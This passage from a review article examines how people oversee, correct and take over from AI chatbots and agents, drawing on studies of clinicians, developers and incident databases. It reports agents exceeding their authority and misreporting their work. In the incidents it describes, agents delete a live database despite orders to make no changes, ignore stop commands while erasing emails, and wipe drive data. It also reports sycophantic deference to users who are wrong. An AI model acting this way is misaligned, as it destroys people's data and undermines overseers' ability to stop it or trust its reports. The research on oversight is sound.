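The survey also shows how people can take over a task without giving up on the tool. One user, whose agent had changed more than it was asked to, discarded all of its changes and made the fix by hand, but rated the failure as only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. For the longer term, users most often proposed changing their instructions, which made up 36% of the measures suggested by those who had experienced the failure. Users tended to propose tighter permissions for agents that overstepped their authority, and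 checking the work themselves for agents that misreported it.

### What people do when a chatbot fails

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how people respond to a failing chatbot. It analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from April and May 2026. To protect privacy, a language model labelled and grouped the conversations, and the researchers saw only the totals. The sample excluded Anthropic's agent products.

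Friction occurred in 49.7% of the conversations. Shao and colleagues define friction as anything that slows a user's progress towards a goal, which includes much more than wrong answers. The user caused the friction in 19% of these conversations, usually by leaving something out of the request, and the model caused it in 39%. In the other 42%, problems on both sides compounded each other, as when the model misread a vague request.

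In conversations with friction, 49.7% of users responded with a repair, such as correcting the chatbot or supplying missing material. Another 22.3% repeated or reworded the request, and 0.8% started again. Repairs led to a productive outcome 61.8% of the time. Some kinds were productive more often, including challenging the chatbot's reasoning (81.5%) and correcting a factual error (76.8%). Rewording tended to be less productive. For example, when users reworded a request after removing an image, the outcome was unproductive 40.4% of the time.

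The difference could arise because a repair gives the chatbot information it lacked, while a reworded request may add nothing new. But users didn't choose their responses at random. Someone who can correct a factual error already knows the fact and may have an easier problem to solve.

A language model labelled friction "productive" if it appeared to lead to clarification, refinement or learning, whether or not the final answer was right. The researchers tested each label on ten conversations and refined the instructions until the model's labels matched theirs on all ten, which is a limited check. A user who wrongly challenges a correct answer might get an agreeable reply and feel that the problem is solved. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, 15 of 17 users said an agent had deferred to them despite evidence that they were wrong.

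Users seemed to work harder when more was at stake. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for tasks with no lasting consequences and 12.4 for tasks where errors could do severe harm, while the share of users who accepted the output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. However, users reworked the output less often on the highest-stakes tasks (52%) than on those one level below (60%), and they asked for explanations more often. Shao and colleagues worry that oversight may weaken where it matters most. But asking for an explanation could also be sensible for someone who lacks the expertise to rewrite a legal document.

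### The conversations that simply end

The 0.8% figure covers only users who started over within the same chat, so it does not measure how often people take control from a chatbot. Shao and colleagues point out that their analysis did not capture people who left the chat altogether.

Closing a chatbot is the nearest equivalent to switching a machine to manual, but it leaves no distinctive trace. If a doctor notices a wrong dose in a chatbot's draft discharge letter, closes the window and writes the letter by hand, the chatbot's record ends with the faulty draft. The record would look the same if the doctor had missed the mistake and sent the draft to the patient, or had corrected the dose in a word processor, or had moved to a different chatbot. An infusion pump, by contrast, can log when someone stops its automatic control.

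Unrecorded takeovers could easily outnumber the recorded restarts. About 124,000 of the conversations contained friction, and about 1,000 of those included a restart. If users gave up and did the task by hand in one in ten of the conversations with friction, that would be about 12,400 takeovers, and none would appear as a restart. Researchers would have to observe what people do outside the chat to count them, for instance by recording their screens or comparing the chatbot's drafts with the finished documents.

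### When another attempt is worth making

A laboratory study can record the whole task, including when someone gives up. In *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*, Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025) had 20 people work in a spreadsheet and a design program with two AI assistants based on GPT-4 models. One assistant tried to do the whole task, while the other automated only simple steps and showed people how to do the rest.

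People made 192 trial-and-error attempts with the fully automated assistant, or about five per task, and 89 with the guided one. About three-quarters of the attempts with the automated assistant involved undoing its mistakes. With the guided assistant, most were improvements such as resizing a shape. Nobody fully completed a task with the automated assistant, and six of the 20 people abandoned it. One computer science professional described feeling "lost and caught in a spiral" of bad decisions about what to ask for next.

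Khurana and colleagues built the automated assistant themselves from a limited set of functions, and it tended to fail on requests that combined several steps. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well current agents would do, but it does suggest that many people keep trying with an assistant that cannot complete the task.

Whether they should depends on what another attempt costs and how likely it is to work. Suppose an attempt takes *r* minutes to write and check, doing the task by hand takes *h* minutes, and the next attempt has a probability *q* of succeeding. Another attempt saves *h* minutes with probability *q*, so it is worth making if

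*q* × *h* > *r*, or *q* > *r* / *h*.

If an attempt takes 3 minutes and the task takes 20 by hand, *q* must be above 15%. The time already spent doesn't change this threshold.

Each failure should lower the user's estimate of *q*, because it is evidence that the tool can't do the task at all. Suppose there is a 60% chance at the start that the tool can do the task, and that if it can, each attempt works half the time.

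| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the tool can do the task | Chance that the next attempt works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 43% | 21% |
| 2 | 27% | 14% |
| 3 | 16% | 8% |

This user should try twice and then do the task by hand. The calculation can change if the user fixes the cause of the failure. For example, if the user realises that the assistant never had the right file and supplies it, the earlier failures are much weaker evidence about the next attempt. Rewording the request usually leaves the user in the same row of the table.

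The calculation also assumes that users can recognise success, but retrying filters out only the mistakes they can see. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of being right, a 50% chance of being plainly wrong and a 20% chance of being wrong but convincing. A user who accepts the first convincing result has a 20% chance of accepting a wrong one if they make only one attempt. With up to three attempts, that chance rises to 35%, while the chance of getting a right one rises from 30% to about 53%.

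Useful persistence and over-reliance can look identical in a log. Trying four times may be sensible if each attempt adds something the tool lacked and the user can reliably test the result. A user who can't judge the answer and would have done better alone can be over-relying on the tool by the second attempt.

### Developers who persist and developers who give up

Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, interviewed 54 developers at a large software company about their use of AI tools. The developers made up 27 pairs of teammates, matched for role, seniority and programming language. In each pair, one developer used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot much more than the other. Over eight weeks, the frequent users used it on a median of 33 days and the infrequent users on a median of 5.5.

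Frequent users tended to respond to problems with what the researchers call adaptive persistence, while infrequent users more often gave up quickly. The groups' mental models also differed. Frequent users tended to think of the tool as a collaborator and experimented with it, whereas infrequent users tended to see it as one more feature of their software.

Both members of a pair worked on the same code for the same manager, so neither the code nor the manager is likely to explain the difference between them. But persistence may have led to frequent use, or frequent use may have taught developers which problems they could get past. The researchers selected people by days of use, not by the quality of their code, so the more persistent developer was not necessarily the better judge of when to persist.

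Giving up quickly can also be rational. A developer who could write the code by hand in five minutes would need a 60% chance of success to justify a three-minute attempt. But this calculation considers only one task, and a failed attempt may reveal part of the tool's error boundary and save time on later tasks. Miller and colleagues describe a "Productivity Pressure Paradox", in which managers demand faster work but give developers no time to learn the tools that might make them faster. Under that pressure, a developer has good reason to drop the tool each time it fails, and so may never learn when it works.

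### Stopping an agent that is already acting

A person can usually end a chatbot's part in a task by closing the window, since its answers have no effect until someone uses them, but an agent may already have acted by then. Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents involving chatbots and agents from two public databases and identified 12 types of failure. They classified 453 as low autonomy, where a person took part at each step, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent took the lead.

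In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and in 54 of these the system had high autonomy. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Even an accurate mental model would not have let someone step in after the deletion began. The operator would have had to expect the problem and restrict the agent's access beforehand.

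In another 42 incidents, someone tried and failed to intervene or hand over to a person. In one, a director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent delete emails from her inbox. She correctly recognized the failure and repeatedly sent commands from her phone telling the agent to stop, but they had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and shut the program down, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

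Taking control may also come too late to help. A user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear temporary files from one project, and the agent deleted an entire section of the computer's drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed, so there was little the user could do by taking over. A clinician who takes over an infusion, by contrast, can still set the next dose by hand.

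These numbers don't measure how common such failures are. The databases contain incidents that attracted public attention, and dramatic losses are more likely to do that than cases where someone stopped an agent in time. The incidents are more useful as evidence of how an intervention can fail.

Wang and colleagues argue that users need controls between full delegation and shutting the agent down, because a rule in a prompt doesn't physically prevent anything. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database although its user had repeatedly told it to make no changes. This casts doubt on better instructions, the remedy that users in Mittal's survey proposed most often. Such instructions may keep an agent from adding unwanted features to a program, but they are a weak defence against a rare and irreversible action.

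### Approving each step

Requiring approval for every action may not prevent failures, even though it seems to return the operator to accepting or rejecting advice. All 12 types of failure in the incident study occurred at low autonomy as well as high. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of "approval fatigue", in which people face so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

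They also cite research in which experienced developers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but departures from an agreed plan made up more than a tenth of the failures in the Reddit posts, and every silent defect in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues passed the required checks.

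Mittal and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis which found that users delegated a task to the company's coding agent in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% in August 2025. These figures don't measure how closely people supervise what they delegate. Counts of approvals and interruptions would be as ambiguous as a hospital's override rate unless researchers also knew which actions deserved approval.

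### The missing comparison in medicine

The pen experiment directly compares a tool whose modes people set themselves with tools that switch modes for them, but its errors, such as a misplaced highlight, have little in common with a wrong dose. The chatbot diagnosis trials don't fill this gap, because they scored physicians' final answers and not how the physicians reached them. A physician who questioned a wrong diagnosis three times before accepting it would get the same score as one who accepted it at once.

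A direct test could give two groups of clinicians the same cases, with the same initial errors from an AI tool. One group could only leave the tool on or switch it off, while the other could also question it, correct it or take over part of the task. Researchers would record how much wrong advice remained in the final decisions, how much correct advice the clinicians rejected and how long they took. They would also have to record corrections that clinicians made by hand, which would not appear in a chat log.

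It isn't obvious which group would do better. Partial control lets a doctor keep a good discharge letter and correct one dose, whereas a clinician who distrusts a blood pressure loop may have to give up all of its benefits because of one fault. But stopping the loop also forces the clinician to reassess the patient and choose a dose, while a doctor who corrects one line of a letter may feel that they have checked it all and miss a second mistake.

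## Training and design that change whether operators step in

A remedy has to address the step where the operator goes wrong. A louder alarm, for example, won't help a clinician who has forgotten how to set the dose by hand. Remedies can also backfire, because making operators more suspicious of bad advice may lead them to reject good advice too.

### Practice, accuracy figures and warning colours

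Letting operators see the tool fail in training can change what they expect of it. In the simulated plant described earlier, people who had seen the system miss faults later made fewer omission errors, but they were just as likely as others to act on a wrong diagnosis. People seem to learn mainly about the failure they practised, so a hospital might need to rehearse a drifting cuff and a blocked pump line separately. Explaining how a tool works is not a reliable substitute, since the longer video about the writing assistant did not help people avoid its mistakes.

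Training programmes are starting to combine lessons with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, for example, describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students hear a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then use a web application with a built-in chatbot.

After finding that AI-trained physicians still followed a chatbot's errors, Qazi and colleagues tried warning physicians at the moment of decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations.

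A control group saw the recommendations alone. The other physicians also saw two cues. The first, an accuracy anchor, was ChatGPT's diagnostic accuracy on standard medical datasets. The second was a numeric rating and a traffic light for the particular case. According to the trial's registration, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in each recommendation, and their average set the colour:

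- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that figure but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That figure covers all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the cues also made physicians doubt correct advice. If the cues had no effect on the three cases with correct advice, the gain on the three flawed cases was about 15 points. If the cues lowered scores by four points on the cases with correct advice, the gain on the flawed cases was about 19 points.

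The difference would matter in a clinic, where far fewer than half of the recommendations are likely to be wrong. If one in ten were wrong, the first pattern would raise the average score by 1.5 points, while the second would lower it by 1.7.

The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The anchor was probably misleading for these six cases. If it was 90%, for instance, a physician would expect fewer than one wrong recommendation, but three were wrong. An accuracy figure can also go out of date, as it did for the participants who had read that the heart-sound AI was 96% accurate.

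### When the confidence signal is wrong

The traffic light may have worked better in the trial than it would in practice. The researchers had planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating answers that ChatGPT had not produced by itself. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, GPT-5.1 may well rate it highly, and the other two models may make the same mistake if they were trained on similar data. The physician would then see an orange or green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

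A reassuring colour could make physicians check less carefully. For example, a physician who catches half of a chatbot's errors without any signal might, with a traffic-light signal, catch 70% of the errors marked red but only 10% of the others.

| Share of errors marked red | Share of all errors the physician catches |
|---|---|
| No signal | 50% |
| 80% | 58% |
| 67% | 50% |
| 40% | 34% |

In this example, the light must mark at least two-thirds of the errors red to avoid doing harm. The strict rule for green gives some protection, because the light can't turn green if any of the three models signals doubt. Researchers could measure the danger directly by showing some physicians a green light beside a wrong recommendation.

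### A tool that declines to answer

A tool can withhold a doubtful answer instead of marking it as doubtful, leaving the decision to the operator. Engineers call this selective prediction. They usually estimate its benefit by simulation, using clinicians' unaided results for cases where the tool gives no answer. This assumes that clinicians who know a tool has withheld its answer decide as they would without the tool.

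In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians decided how to treat patients in written cases of acute respiratory failure, which is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or COPD, alone or in any combination. Each cause has its own treatment.

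Each clinician treated three patients alone and then six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. For three of the six, the researchers chose cases in which the AI was likely to mislead clinicians about at least one condition. They randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the AI might or might not have rated the condition as likely.

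For the conditions with potentially harmful scores, the results were as follows.

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Absent conditions that clinicians treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Present conditions that clinicians left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still left more conditions untreated than they had without AI. Clinicians who saw "the model defers to you" left about as many real conditions untreated as those who saw a misleading score, such as one that called pneumonia unlikely in a patient who had it.

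Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the AI had found nothing. Alternatively, the displayed conditions may have come to mind more easily. If a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the screen shows a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia, the clinician may treat the heart failure and stop, because it explains the breathlessness. But clinicians had to rate the likelihood of all three conditions in every case, so they can't simply have forgotten about pneumonia.

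Operators may also have learned from other tools that no alert means no problem, as is usually true of prescribing software. If this habit were the main cause, clinicians who had used decision support before should have been the most affected. But their rate of untreated conditions rose by only 2 percentage points over their unaided rate, compared with 13 points for clinicians who had not used it. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

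Everyone treated the unaided cases first, so tiredness or practice may have contributed to the rise in untreated conditions. Neither can easily explain the difference in unnecessary treatment between the two AI groups, because the researchers formed those groups at random.

Real tools would probably do worse than this one, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. They also deliberately hid some correct scores, about 11% of those withheld. A real tool would have to estimate which of its scores are wrong, so it would show some wrong scores and might hide many more correct ones. Hiding a correct score prevents clinicians from rejecting it, but they still lose its benefit.

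For these conditions, withholding the scores was better than showing them, because it greatly reduced unnecessary treatment and barely changed the number of untreated conditions. But withholding them was no better than having no AI, and possibly worse. Jabbour and colleagues note that leaving respiratory failure untreated may do more harm than treating it unnecessarily, for example when a patient with a severe infection gets antibiotics too late.

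### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Operators can weigh a tool's advice more independently if they have already reached their own view, so some interfaces require them to record an answer before they see the tool's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem before they can accept a suggested answer.

People seem to defer more to an AI when they see its answer first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article, describes a 2026 study that found this effect among nearly 800 people who diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. Even physicians deferred more, particularly when the AI gave a written explanation. But physicians' accuracy held steady overall when the AI was wrong, while lay people's fell by about 21%.

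Deferring less to AI is not always an improvement. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared two orders of consulting an AI among 70 US physicians in 2026. Each physician had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's analysis. Both groups also saw a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed.

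Physicians scored an average of 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they saw the AI second and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points. However, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

Following the AI's advice was usually wise, because the AI scored about 87% alone and the researchers did not plant any errors. In the group that answered first, the AI's analysis raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

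Whether answering first helps depends on how good the tool is. Suppose a physician is right in 75% of cases, and the physician's errors are independent of the AI's. When only one of them is right, the physician sides with the AI 80% of the time after seeing its answer first, but only 50% of the time after answering first. In 100 cases, the results would be:

| AI accuracy | Who answers first | Right answers abandoned for wrong advice | Right advice rejected | Final answers correct |
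|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | AI | 8 | 4 | 85 |
| 87% | Physician | 5 | 11 | 81 |
| 50% | AI | 30 | 3 | 55 |
| 50% | Physician | 19 | 6 | 63 |

When operators record their own answer before seeing the AI's, they reject more of its advice, both right and wrong. This helps if the AI is poor, but if it is good, the correct advice they lose outweighs the errors they catch. Answering first should therefore have helped in the heart-sound experiment, where the AI got steadily worse, but it didn't, and people may still abandon an answer they have recorded.

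Whether the physician or the AI answers first can also affect the AI's answer. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that all three of the physician's initial diagnoses also appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, but in only 3% when the AI had. The AI had apparently been influenced by the physicians' answers, so a physician who took its agreement as confirmation would partly be relying on their own opinion. Designers could prevent this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

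Answering first may also take longer. Physicians averaged 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap grew to 92 seconds, or about half an hour over 20 patients, after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, all from the answer-first group. This estimate is rough because the excluded physicians may have differed from the others in other ways.

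### Controls between automatic and off

An operator who suspects a fault may hesitate if the only choices are to leave the tool running or shut it down. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that designers should provide a range of temporary interventions. In one example, a car is parking itself when the driver sees young children approaching. The driver can pause the car until they have passed, steer by hand for a while, or tell it to change direction further from an obstacle.

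Herrmann describes six kinds of intervention. Four of them could apply to the blood pressure loop as follows.

| Intervention | Possible use with the blood pressure loop |
|---|---|
| Interrupt the process for a time | Hold the dose steady while a nurse moves the patient's arm |
| Take over detailed control for a time | Set the dose by hand until a separate cuff gives a reading |
| Change data or limits for a time | Replace the finger cuff's reading with the separate cuff's |
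| Explore the effect of a change | See what dose the loop would give at the corrected pressure |

The other two are changing the rules for a future period and adjusting several linked processes at once.

Partial controls could lead operators to step in sooner, and they would be right to do so. In the earlier example, the clinician took control after the second low reading, when the odds of a failure had passed the threshold of 1/3. Suppose a partial control is just as effective against a failure but does only half as much harm when the loop is sound. The threshold falls to 1/6, so the clinician should use the control after the first low reading.

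Herrmann's interventions end after a set time or event, and the automation then resumes, so operators can't forget to switch it back on. This is useful when the problem is temporary, like the children near the car. But if a blood pressure cuff is still drifting when the time runs out, the automation will go back to giving the wrong dose. For a suspected fault, it would be safer to require a new independent reading before automatic control resumes.

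Stepping in can also teach operators about a tool. Herrmann imagines a plant operator who is warned that a pump is about to fail. The operator gets a spare ready but leaves the old pump running to see whether the prediction is right. This is a sensible way to learn the tool's error boundary when a failure would do little harm, but not when the pump is keeping a patient alive.

Herrmann's chapter proposes such controls but doesn't test whether they improve decisions. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, provide some evidence of what supervising an AI is like over a longer period. For three months, they followed eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each week, the tutors reviewed at least five anonymised conversations and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour.

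The tutors found the work repetitive and didn't know whether their feedback made any difference. Partway through, the researchers made six changes to the interface. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the work more stimulating, and a sharing feature gave them a sense of community. But they remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. The researchers used the feedback to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer had wanted to check its quality first.

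Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't make up for interventions that have no visible effect. Operators who never see a result may eventually stop looking for errors. But the study didn't measure how many errors the tutors caught or how often they objected to good answers. The tutors also reviewed finished conversations, so they couldn't stop a bad answer from reaching a student.

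### Keeping the skill to take over

Even good controls help little if the operator can no longer do the task well. As operators lose manual skill, it becomes reasonable for them to stay with a failing tool for longer. In a survey of US health workers reported by Scientific American, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

Much of the debate concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen. Some polyps are adenomas, which may become cancerous. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced this AI in late 2021 and then used it on some examination dates but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648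 done without AI in the three months after.

The share of unaided examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. However, the average number of adenomas found per examination did not change significantly, and neither did the number of advanced ones.

The study can't show that AI caused the fall, because the doctors examined different patients in the two periods. The later group had more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, so this difference should have raised the detection rate. But there may have been other differences, and Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. Shorter inspections could have lowered detection without any loss of skill.

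In a published reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may redirect their attention when AI takes over part of a task. For example, they might spend less time scanning for polyps and more time making sure they can see the whole bowel wall. This shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The reply recommends regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it.

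Occasionally switching the AI off may not be enough. The Polish doctors were already doing some examinations without AI, and detection fell in those examinations. Responding to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and colleagues describe their findings as a source of hypotheses rather than proof. They also suggest that doctors' reduced unaided performance may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in randomised trials. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which detection was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. If exposure to AI had lowered the unaided rate by six points, that would account for most of the eight-point difference, but Zhou points out that this depends on who performed the unaided examinations.

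A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
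| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The two studies may not conflict. Pedersen and colleagues measured unaided performance after the AI was removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients, so any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, similar in size to the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors had on average 17 more months of practice in the last phase than in the first, which could have hidden some loss.

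A three-year Japanese study also found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline. In their 2026 *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers urge caution because the doctors worked both with and without AI throughout, which makes the effects hard to separate.

Looking for polyps is only one part of a doctor's skill, and other parts may fade faster. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of airline pilots who had spent most of their careers flying with automation. Their skills in scanning instruments and controlling the aircraft were rusty but largely intact. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position, remembering the next steps and recognising instrument failures, the last of which is the skill an operator needs when a tool fails.

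Macnamara and colleagues warn that experts may not notice their skills declining. A surgeon who operates successfully with an AI every week has little reason to suspect that operating without it has become harder. Periodic tests without the AI could reveal the decline. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, propose that trainees first assess a case alone, then see the AI's answer and explain what it added and where it might be wrong. They do not test whether this preserves skill.

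Operators who take over also have to keep going when the task gets difficult. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied this in three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the second, some people solved fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 71% of them, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. The AI group skipped slightly more problems, but that difference was not statistically significant.

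The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The two groups had scored similarly on a test beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for hints prevents the loss. The participants also weren't professionals and could skip problems without consequences, whereas a doctor whose AI stops working has much more practice at the task and much stronger reasons to finish it.

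### Isolated errors and continuing failures

Studies have tested most of these remedies only on isolated errors. Physicians in the traffic-light trial saw each planted error once and then moved on to another patient, whereas a clinician using a cuff that drifts has to decide at every reading whether to intervene.

| Remedy | Tested on | Kind of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing missed faults in training | 24 people at a simulated plant | Missed faults and a wrong diagnosis | Fewer omission errors, no fewer commission errors |
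| Accuracy figure and confidence colours | 72 physicians | Separate written cases | Higher scores across right and wrong advice combined |
| Withholding doubtful answers | 259 clinicians | Separate written cases | Less unnecessary treatment than with wrong scores, but as many untreated conditions |
| Answering before seeing the AI | 70 physicians | Separate written cases without planted errors | No clear difference in overall score |
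| Answering before seeing the AI | 48 physicians and final-year medical students | An AI that got steadily worse | No improvement |

Answering first is the only remedy here tested on medical professionals using a tool that kept getting worse, but in that test participants judged one recording at a time and had no automatic process to stop. The tutors supervised a real AI for three months, but the researchers did not introduce a failure or measure how quickly anyone noticed one. The colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors worked without AI, not whether they recognised that it was failing.
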